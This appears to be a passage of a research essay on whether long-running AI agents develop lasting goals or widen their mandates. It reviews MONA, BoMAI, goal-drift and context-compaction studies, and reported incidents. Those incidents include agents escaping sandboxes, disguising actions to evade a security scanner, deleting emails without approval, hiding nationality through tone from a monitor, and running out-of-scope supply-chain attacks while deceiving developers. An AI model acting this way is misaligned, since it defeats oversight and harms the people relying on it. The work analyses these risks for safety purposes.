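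Hubinger's example is Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. He argues that training on a task like it would select for acquiring resources, self-preservation and gathering influence. That is plausible for behaviour inside the business, where an agent has to build up cash and avoid bankruptcy. But the training would not necessarily teach the agent to resist an owner. If no owner ever tries to close the simulated business, the agent is never rewarded for preventing a closure. Developers could also include episodes in which an owner decides to close a profitable business, and reward the agent for closing it properly.

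A supporter of Hubinger could reply that an agent already pretending to be obedient would close every simulated shop without complaint. The closing exercises would therefore need to come early, before the agent had a long-term goal to protect. Later exercises might mainly teach it what developers wanted to see.

Training may also produce a narrower motive than a desire for profit. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to the way training grades tasks that are hard to check. A model can earn reward on such tasks by appearing to succeed, and the habit could carry over into real use. The shop's agent might then care more about how the monthly accounts looked than about the shop's profit.

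Such a motive might change over years of work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that a more ambitious one could replace it while agents are at work, and that one running copy of a model could pass its new aim to others. A shop agent that works in sessions could pass a new aim to later sessions through its notes. The agent would then have a long-term goal that no training episode had rewarded.

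### The case that training teaches agents to follow the prompt

Developers train general-purpose models on many tasks besides running profitable shops. Suppose that among 1,000 simulated shops, 600 owners want profit, 200 want to break even while serving a village, and 200 want to sell everything and close by Friday. An agent that always pursues profit will do badly in 400 of them, while one that follows its assignment can do well in all 1,000. Training also includes programming, mathematics and office work, so following the assignment in the prompt is the habit that earns reward most widely.

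This would explain why agents can work hard at a task and show little interest in getting another. An agent that had come to love finishing tasks would have a reason to look for more. This would also fit the fact that the agent in *Agentic-imodels* needed prompting to keep going.

Varied training matters because a model trained only on similar assignments may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment with a small neural network that learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network walked past it towards the corner. An agent trained only on shops whose owners wanted profit could make the same kind of mistake, pursuing profit when an owner wanted to close.

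However, even when assignments vary widely, money, information and access help with nearly all of them, and Kokotajlo suggests that a model might come to want them for their own sake. To discourage that, developers would need episodes in which the agent had to return money, give up a password or let someone else take over. A schemer would still do well in these episodes, since it would follow any assignment that earned reward.

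In his forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, Kokotajlo considers what an advanced agent might want. He and two of his co-authors on the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in the agent's behaviour. The figures add up to more than 100% because an agent could have several goals. The examples from the shop are only illustrations.

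| What the agent pursues | Possible example in the shop | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written rules | Obeys a rule even where its writers meant something else | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | Does what they meant, despite a badly worded rule | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Counts misleading accounts as honest if every figure is true | 70% | 40% | 50% |
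| Reward | Does whatever would have scored well in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Something that went with reward | Builds up cash whatever the owner wants | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | Acts like an AI from a novel | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | Pursues profit in a shop and accuracy in a laboratory | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed together | Gives up some profit to be more honest | 40% | 90% | 80% |

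These are guesses, and the three authors describe themselves as extremely uncertain, but each gives at least an 80% chance that the agent has different goals in different situations. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that maximises profit but would turn to disaster relief if people outside its doors were begging for help. The company pursues one goal until something triggers the other. If it were always weighing profit against relief, it would also donate to distant disasters.

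If preferences work like this, training on simulated shops needn't produce an agent that wants profit everywhere. But an indefinite assignment keeps the agent in the situation where it does want profit, so the owner needs to know what would end that situation. The agent might have learned to pursue profit while the owner wants a shop, in which case it would stop when she sends a closing letter. Or it might have learned to pursue profit whenever it is surrounded by stock, prices and customers, in which case it would continue until the shelves are empty. Both rules would produce the same behaviour in training unless some owners closed their shops while there was still stock to sell.

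Agents may not need much training on long tasks to do long work either. *What goals will AIs have?*, another version of the forecast, assumes that week-long tasks make up only a tiny part of the agent's training. In that scenario, the agent can still work alone for weeks because it has generalised from shorter tasks. If real models can do this, running a shop well for a year won't show that an agent's training ever rewarded a year-long plan.

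Carlsmith, Hubinger and Kokotajlo rely mainly on argument rather than on experiments that vary the length of training tasks and measure the effects on other tasks. Hubinger called for research on models deliberately given the suspected fault. Researchers could usefully train two copies of a model on the same total number of simulated shop days, one in 30-day episodes and the other in year-long episodes. They could then give both copies an unrelated job and withdraw it halfway through. If the copy trained on long episodes resisted more often, even after clear orders, the result would directly support Hubinger's argument. If both copies stopped but the one trained on long episodes planned better, that would be evidence that developers could teach long-range skill without a lasting goal.

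### Rewarding one step at a time

Training doesn't have to cover as long a period as the work does. Carlsmith imagines someone asking an AI for a legal and ethical way to make a billion dollars by the end of next year. The AI cares only about the reward she gives for each step it suggests. If she can recognise a good step, even one she couldn't have thought of, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars, so the long-term aim comes from her judgement. If she judges badly, Carlsmith expects the AI to suggest plans that look good but fail, not plans for taking power.

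Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it:

reward now + g × next reward + g² × reward after that + …

MONA gives it credit only for

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She makes it without seeing what the action leads to.

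In ordinary training, the agent tries the refit, profits rise over the following months, and the training software credits the refit with the increase. Under MONA, the agent proposes the refit and the overseer judges whether it is a good idea. If her approval is worth more than the 1,000 the refit costs, the agent learns to refit. Later profits never change the score for that decision. Her approval plays the same role as the terminal value in a rolling-horizon plan with a horizon of one step.

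The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several actions to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Suppose the agent could adopt bookkeeping software in January that lets it alter old entries, then use it in June to report false profits. Ordinary training could teach the whole scheme, because the reward in June also reinforces the choice made in January. Under MONA, the reward for adopting the software depends only on how useful the overseer thinks it is in January. If she sees no benefit in it, the agent has nothing to gain by adopting it, even if she doesn't suspect fraud.

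Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar danger in an agent trained to make money with a computer. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner detects the code, but further ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code so the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would bring the agent no extra reward unless the overseer thought it was useful.

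### What the MONA experiments found

Two of the experiments gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, two-step jobs. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that a poor program could pass. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward and wrote better programs. The researchers repeated both kinds of training ten times.

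In the other, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances more doubtfully, without mentioning either nationality. The monitor almost never flagged these descriptions. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model, whose score did not fall sharply, did about as well as possible without using nationality.

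A third experiment varied the training horizon, meaning how many steps of later reward counted toward each action. In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 at every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA didn't learn to cheat, but agents with longer training horizons did. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, though at some intermediate horizons they still performed well without cheating.

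This supports the idea that the training horizon can matter separately from the length of the job. But the grid-world agent was not a language model, and the language-model experiments had only two steps, whereas a year of shopkeeping has thousands. None of the three tested whether an agent would stop when its principal withdrew the assignment.

MONA also works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and based the approval on the result. The model being trained learned to influence the fixed copy through its tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. A shop owner who based her approval on the following month's sales would bring back the same kind of incentive.

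Even with proper approval, an agent could still cheat within a single step by misleading the overseer about the action she is judging. MONA removes one source of pressure towards a lasting profit goal, but it doesn't remove a goal the model already has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a "character" instilled by developers might pursue schemes that MONA doesn't reward.

MONA also makes some good strategies harder to learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have struggled to teach that move, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. A shop agent might likewise miss a pricing strategy that would have worked but that no one could explain in advance. Developers could train the agent on results a few steps ahead, which would usually improve performance but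 allow more room for cheating. The researchers propose MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer reliably judge. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they think monitoring is enough.

### Keeping the agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI, an agent whose horizon is limited to a single episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a locked, sealed room with a human operator, who makes requests and gives rewards after the agent answers. The episode ends when the operator leaves.

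At the start of an episode, the agent uses everything it has seen so far to choose the most probable model of its world. It then plans for as much reward as possible before the episode ends. It sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions instead, more often when it expects to learn more. Unlike a MONA agent, it can plan across every step of an episode. But it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the door opens and the rewards are final. Any money or power it gained outside would therefore come too late to increase its reward for that episode.

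An owner could use such an agent indefinitely. Each morning she would go in, ask what to order and charge, score the advice, and leave to carry it out. The agent would learn from earlier mornings but plan only for the current morning's reward. It would have no reason to care whether she came back the next day, so its continuation value would be zero no matter how many years this went on. But if she came back in spring and changed January's scores, the agent would have a reason to care about what happened outside.

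The formal guarantee also requires the agent to understand that events outside the room don't affect its reward. A mistaken model of the world might fit everything the agent had seen in the room but wrongly treat its reward as depending on something outside. Cohen and colleagues assume that any such model accurate enough for the agent to keep would need more memory than a correct model of the room, so they have the agent favour models that use less memory. They prove that if this preference is strong enough, the agent will very probably end up with no goals outside the room. They found limited support for the assumption in a public set of test problems, where memory use among above-median agents rose with the size of the environment.

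Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable", meaning that no real computer could run it. They prove that it will eventually earn at least about as much reward as its human mentor, but they argue only informally that it is safe before then. The reward also depends on convincing the operator, so the agent may give her a persuasive wrong answer. They suggest that she ask in the next episode for the best argument against that answer, and repeat this as her understanding improves.

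Even a practical version would run a shop badly. It could recommend prices, but it couldn't answer the phone, place an order or deal with a burst pipe after the owner had gone home. The arrangement would suit a research programme better, because a scientist could take one proposed experiment out of the room at a time. If a data centre's cooling needed adjusting through the night, an operator would have to keep going in and out.

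## Whether long-running agents widen their mandates

An owner can leave an instruction in place for years and lose track of how the agent interprets it. Suppose the owner of the shop can revoke her agent's objective at any time, and the agent would close the shop the day she asked. By its third year, it is also letting out the flat upstairs and lending money to the bakery. She assigned neither job, but each grew out of something the agent was already doing, and its notes list both under "current duties". The agent would give up the flat if she told it to, but she may not know that it is letting it out.

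A mandate can widen in at least five ways. An agent may fill gaps in a vague instruction, come to pursue a means as an end, or chase a measure instead of what the measure was supposed to track. It may also write its own next tasks, or lose the limits on its task when a model summarises its notes. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Gaps in a vague instruction

The instruction "Run this shop at a profit" doesn't cover the flat, the pavement outside or the customers' email addresses. The agent has to fill most such gaps itself, or it would constantly be asking the owner about minor matters such as light bulbs. But a single decision can become a precedent. If the agent emails regular customers about a new loaf and the owner doesn't object, perhaps because she hasn't noticed, it may soon record a weekly newsletter in its notes as part of the job.

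The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) left a gap of this kind in its tests of hacking ability in July 2026. The instructions named the simulated networks the agents were to attack and several systems they were to leave alone. The institute also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use that access, and the institute thinks this may have contributed to what followed.

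AISI found agents acting outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. The 19 cases it counted were parts of a few connected behaviours, not separate incidents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. Most of the cases came from one Mythos 5 agent that kept up the same line of activity, so they are better evidence of how far one agent can go than of how often agents exceed the scope of a test.

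### A means that becomes an end

Suppose the owner tells the agent to save 5,000 for a refit and then carry out the refit. For months the agent cuts costs and turns down purchases. When the balance reaches 5,000, it keeps saving. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use the term *intrinsification* for when an AI system adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective.

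Researchers looked for early signs of this in a simulated investment firm. An agent managed the firm's shares each quarter, with the assigned goal of minimising carbon emissions. The researchers instructed it to pursue profit until the firm's assets reached a set level, and then to return to cutting emissions. The agent had to notice for itself when the assets reached that level. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 quarters, and then observed the agent for ten more.

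Three of the four models tested drifted substantially, GPT-4o mini after only 16 quarters. They drifted more after longer profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. Failing to sell was the more common fault in the other models too. A shop agent with the same fault might stop cutting costs once it had saved enough, but leave the money in the account instead of ordering the refit.

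Arike and colleagues also tested agents that had no temporary goal but received emails and news articles favouring a different objective. None of these messages ordered the agent to switch objectives. The drift score was the fall in the share of available money that the agent put into suitable investments, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the instructions simply stated a goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was cutting emissions. Drift fell sharply when the researchers added that the stated goal was the agent's only one and that it should ignore the other objective.

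That remedy has a drawback. A shop agent told to care only about profit would be less likely to drift into running a charity, but it would also be less likely to listen when a neighbour complained about the noise.

These agents may have drifted because they tend to continue whatever pattern is in their own record, and not because profit had become their goal. When the researchers replaced an agent's earlier replies with random text, more of this text led to more drift, while a single filler message of the same length had much less effect. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The shop agent might keep saving because its record contains two hundred decisions to save, in which case clearing out the old entries would end the habit.

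Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept pursuing the wrong objective, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned one. Most models recovered in a second simulation, where agents set the order of the queue in a hospital emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting.

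This gives an owner another reason to read the notes before a new model takes over, because a model that is reliable when it starts fresh may still pick up its predecessor's habits from them.

Menon and colleagues also changed the assignment itself, rewriting an agent's standing instructions to call for lower emissions after it had pursued profit for 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

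The researchers edited the instructions without telling the agents, so those that carried on may not have noticed the change, or may have given more weight to the long record of profit-seeking that followed. Either would look, from the outside, like having an unconditional objective. A shop owner who edits her agent's instructions should also tell it about the change.

### A measure that replaces what it measured

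The owner wants good service but can't watch the counter all day, so she asks the agent to keep the shop's online rating above 4.5 stars. The agent starts giving a free biscuit to anyone who leaves a five-star review. The rating rises while the queue gets longer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

The agent may also drop the upper limit on its target. The owner would have been content with a rating of 4.5, but the agent may keep trying to raise it to 4.9 or 5.0, and spend more on biscuits than the higher rating could bring in.

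*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect limits of this sort over many turns. In one task, a model had to keep a quantity near 100 by choosing how much to add each turn, while random changes pushed it up or down. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but if the quantity strayed more than 10 from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each completed ten runs of 100 turns.

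Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to control. When they had two, each sometimes behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began making almost every addition five units larger than the last, and it finished nearly 11,000 units above the target. By the scoring formula, it earned 325 points on turn 99 for what it added and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

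In some of the runs with two targets, the models turned bounded targets into open-ended maximising. The few failures in runs with one target didn't follow that pattern. Goodhart's law doesn't explain the maximising well, because the models saw every reward and penalty separately, and the behaviour the researchers wanted also scored best. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or falling back on an assumption that more is better, but they didn't test these explanations.

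They also report no overall failure rates, and both models were small and are now out of date, so the results don't show that a current agent would fill the storeroom with flour. But an owner whose agent has to keep both stock and cash within limits has reason to check the two separately, and to keep checking after the first good month.

### Limits that drop out of the notes

When an agent's record gets too long for the model to take in, the harness usually has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. Suppose the owner wrote in January, "Never buy from Harlow's." The summary in March lists suppliers, debts and unfinished repairs, but leaves out Harlow's because the owner's shop buys nothing there. In June the agent finds that Harlow's has the cheapest flour in town, and its record no longer includes the instruction not to buy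 there.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such an instruction a *side constraint*. It governs how an agent does a task and stays in force until the user withdraws it or its scope ends. Removing it leaves the task intact, so its loss is easy to miss.

Prompted by a report that an agent had deleted emails belonging to Meta's director of AI alignment, researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

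The summaries kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

In a larger set of tests, mostly with openly available models, Wang and colleagues found that summaries retained 17% of side constraints on average. Summaries were more likely to retain constraints that users worded firmly or stated late in the conversation.

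Stronger models also leave limits out of their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The summary prompt had specifically asked for constraints that should persist.

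Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions of people working with coding agents. They identified 269 constraints from users and checked which ones were still in the next summary.

| What the user had specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All constraints | 19% |

This pattern is bad for whoever wrote the mandate, because the objective tends to survive while the limits disappear. They may not notice it from the results, either. For the two models in the study that can take in the most text, the frequency of compaction made little difference to task performance, so a shop owner who looked only at profit might conclude that nothing had changed.

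Agents can also break rules that are still in their context. In Salle and colleagues' programming runs, cheating began before the first compaction, when the agent still had the rules. The researchers suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in its summary, in which case the cheating would cause the omission.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the effect of leaving the limits on an agent's authority out of a summary of its record. Agents never exceeded their authority when they had the full record or a summary that kept the limits, but they did in 87% of cases when the summary omitted them. The settings were "high-yield", so 87% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work. The results do suggest that shortening the record is harmless if the limits stay in.

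The obvious remedy is to record constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and copy any constraints into a list, which they added to the summary. The list captured more than 90% of constraints, and agents complied with 93% to 96% of them. A shop owner could write such a list herself and have the harness put it at the start of every session, in a file the agent can read but not edit.

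### Writing its own next tasks

An agent working without an end date has to decide what to do next, and it usually records the decision in its notes. Suppose an agent running a shop notes one evening that the empty unit on Bridge Street looks cheap. In the next session it adds, "Ask about the rent." A week later its list includes "Complete the Bridge Street lease". The owner's requests and the agent's own ideas look alike in the file, so nothing there prompts the agent to check who wanted a second shop.

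Something similar happened on a small scale in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment. The user had asked only for suggestions, but in one session the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. The summary had dropped a limit and added a new task, in words the agent could not distinguish from the user's.

Menon and colleagues' takeovers are also relevant, since some models continued a course that another agent had set. Neither experiment followed an agent through months of tasks it had set for itself, so this route has less direct evidence than the loss of limits. But it is easy to guard against. Each task in the notes could include the name of whoever asked for it and the line of the mandate it serves. If a task traces back only to another task that the agent wrote, the agent should ask the owner before starting it.

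### A model trained for long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model widening its mandate in real use. In a limited internal trial, staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it.

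In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's rules called for entrants to post on GitHub, a public site. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions and then posted on GitHub.

The two instructions conflicted, and a person might have followed the wrong one by mistake. But the sandbox was there to prevent outside access, so running into it should have made clear which instruction applied. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the model's method, and several later records built on it. Similarly, if an owner discovers that her agent has told a rival about her supplier, she can order it not to do so again, but the rival will still know who the supplier is.

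In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had already submitted successful answers, and it tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. Its goal had shifted from solving the problem to having the right answer. The model was quite open about this in its comments to the user and its reasoning, so an agent can exceed its mandate without hiding anything from its principal.

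OpenAI suspended access to the model, then built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of judging each action alone. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

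When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. The company reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access. But it gave no rates, and a replayed session doesn't always lead to the same misbehaviour, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the safeguards.

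### How often agents left their scope in simulation

AISI published its comparison of three OpenAI models in September 2026. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release in simulated security exercises, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. It counted how often a model went outside the exercise to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none, though it had a smaller set of tests. Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. Even after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked other systems, so vague instructions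 can't have been the whole explanation.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

The rise from zero to 29.2% probably reflects skill as well as willingness, since a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail to complete it. The exercises also instructed the models to break into systems, so a shop owner can't use the rates to estimate how often her agent would exceed its authority. The institute mainly cautions that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation. But similar things have happened outside simulations. According to Help Net Security, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations escaped in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models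 and data.

OpenAI later cancelled the release of Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what it had done. AISI suggests sandboxes and monitoring as further protection, but warns that both may become less reliable as models improve.

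### Telling widening from error and initiative

The owner comes back from a month away to find 400 loaves in the storeroom, a new awning over the window and a contract to cater three weddings. The agent had meant to order 40 loaves. It replaced the awning, within its repair budget, because the old one had torn. It took on the weddings because they were profitable. She didn't ask for any of these, but only the weddings suggest that the agent has a different idea of its job from hers.

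She can sort such cases by asking what it would take to change the agent's behaviour.

| What she does | If this settles the matter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether the act was part of the job, before hearing how it turned out | Legitimate initiative | The awning |
| Corrects the agent's facts but not its mandate | Plain error | The 400 loaves |
| Restates the mandate and its limits | Mandate widening | The weddings |
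| Finds that the agent still carries on | The agent is pursuing something other than its assignment | It takes wedding bookings under another name |

She should judge the act before she knows the result, because the weddings will look more like initiative if they made 2,000, and the awning will look less like initiative if it blew down. She should also repeat the test on several copies of the agent, restored from the day before the act, because a model may act differently each time. Some copies would get corrected facts and others a restated mandate.

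By this test, much of what happened in the inbox experiment was widening. The agent had no false beliefs about the emails to correct, but reminding it of the limit cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half. Astra still attacked occasionally after the institute rewrote its instructions, which is more worrying because the limits were then clear. But these attacks don't prove that Astra had a lasting goal of its own. It may have focused so much on completing the exercise that it gave the limits too little weight.

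Some of the minor incidents that OpenAI's safeguards missed are harder to classify. In one, many of the model's processes had frozen, and it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command failed to run. This was an error if the model had misjudged how much the command would affect. In another, a machine the model had been using disappeared, and it searched its user's other machines and tried to get into some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. Telling it where the machine had gone might have stopped the search. If it had kept looking after being told, that would suggest it had come to see exploring other people's machines as part of its work.

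### When the owner said "use your judgement"

An owner who tells her agent to use its judgement has asked it to decide what the job requires. If she then dislikes the weddings, a defender of the agent could say that she merely disagrees with its judgement and that it hasn't exceeded its mandate.

Sometimes the defender would be right. If she told the agent to expand the business however it saw fit, including into new lines of work, then catering was within its mandate. In that case, her complaint is about the mandate she wrote, and she should narrow it.

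An instruction to "use your judgement" usually covers choices within a job. If a bakery assistant is told this when he asks about discounting stale bread, he doesn't take it as permission to sell the bakery's equipment. What the phrase authorises depends on the question it answered and the limits already in place.

Astra's behaviour in the AISI tests is a harder case, because it often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never asked, so in that respect Astra behaved better. Whoever sets up a system to give that answer to every request also bears some responsibility for the result.

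Even so, the reply was poor evidence of consent. It didn't mention the attack, and a general remark doesn't normally cancel a specific limit. In some runs, Astra noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If it believed no person had read its request, it had no grounds for thinking that a person had agreed to it.

An indefinite assignment also widens what "use your judgement" covers. When the owner said it in January, she had in mind a shop with one counter and four suppliers. Three years later, the agent is using the same permission to make decisions about a much larger business, relying on notes it wrote itself and summaries that may have left out some of her limits. She could avoid this by limiting the permission to a subject, a sum and a date, as in "use your judgement on repairs under 300 until 30 November".

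However broadly she words the permission, it should exclude anything that would make it harder for her to take the permission back. If the agent locked her out of the accounts because it judged that the shop would be safer that way, she could no longer correct its judgement about anything else.

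## Whether bounded assignments can compete commercially

A mandate that lapses on 30 November protects a café owner only if she takes the time that day to read the accounts, decide what the agent may do next and sign for another term. A competitor whose agent has no end date can skip this work and charge less for coffee. Renewable mandates could therefore be safer than endless ones and still disappear, because the firms using them lose customers or switch to endless mandates.

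### Drexler's services and Gwern's agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could match and then exceed people at every kind of work without anybody building an all-purpose agent with its own goals. He describes a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources and delivers the result. One might forecast demand, another design a circuit, and a third check the design for faults. Building a new service is also a set of bounded tasks, so existing services could help with that too, and in time the collection could do anything people wanted, including AI research. Drexler concludes that an all-purpose agent would offer buyers little that the services didn't.

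A shop owner could run her business this way. Each quarter she would ask a planning service for three plans and choose one. Other services would place the orders and set the prices, and an auditing service from a different company would check the books. The work would get done, but only the owner would need to care whether the shop stayed open. She could test each service on problems whose answers she knew, buy each from the best provider, and replace a bad one without losing the others. She wouldn't have to approve every step. Drexler argues that human oversight of AI development need not slow it down much, because people can set directions and check results while machines handle the many small steps.

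The writer Gwern Branwen argues the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI gives answers or advice and leaves people to act on them, while an agent AI acts for itself. Gwern expects agents to win, partly because people are slow and expensive. Advice to cut the price of bread at four o'clock is no use if the owner is away until five. He also thinks that being able to act makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run, how long to think about each problem and how to design its next version will learn faster than one that works with whatever people give it. If he is right, even a company that wants only good advice has a reason to buy an agent.

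This reasoning can also apply to renewals. Once an agent sets the prices, the slowest part of running the shop may be the owner's approval of suppliers. If she hands that over too, it may be her monthly review, and a rival who drops the review gains the same sort of advantage as the first shopkeeper who let an agent set prices. A day's wait for a signature delays more work as agents get faster.

But much of Gwern's case is against systems that wait for a person before they act, and an agent with a thirty-day mandate doesn't do that. It can cut the price of bread at four o'clock as promptly as an agent with no end date. His point about learning is more of a problem for renewable terms, though a good handover file would keep much of what the agent had learned about the shop's customers.

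Drexler's case is weakest where the work doesn't divide neatly. A burst pipe in a shop affects orders, staff, insurance and deliveries on the same morning, and somebody has to deal with them together. If the owner does it, she is the bottleneck that Gwern describes. If a coordinating service does it every day for years, the services together start to look like an agent running the shop. A supporter of Drexler could answer that each service's only goal is still its own task, and that keeping the shop open doesn't advance any of those goals. Whether that is true depends on how the sellers have trained the services.

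The two arguments are compatible with agents that act for themselves within terms people set. Whether such agents can compete depends on how much a renewal costs and how much damage it prevents.

### How long a term a firm would choose

Suppose each review costs the owner C, counting her time and any trade she loses while the agent waits. Between reviews, small faults build up. The agent overpays one supplier, then misprices a few products, then stops reordering something that used to sell. On the first day after a review these faults cost about h, on the second day about 2h, and so on. Over a term of T days they cost roughly hT²/2, so the average cost per day, including the review, is

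C/T + hT/2.

Longer terms spread the cost of the review over more days but give faults longer to grow. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens when

T = √(2C/h).

| Cost of a review (C) | Daily growth in losses (h) | Best term | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 10 days | 40 |
| 200 | 1 | 20 days | 20 |
| 50 | 4 | 5 days | 20 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 100 days | 4 |

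Better agents would get longer terms, but the terms grow slowly because of the square root. An agent a hundred times more reliable, as in the last row, would justify a term only ten times as long. In this model, no firm does best with an endless term as long as faults keep building up and a review can fix them. Cheaper reviews make the best term shorter, so if companies sold good tools for checking an agent's work, their customers would check more often.

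The owner doesn't need to get the term exactly right. With the figures in the first row, a term of 5 days or 20 days costs 50 a day instead of 40.

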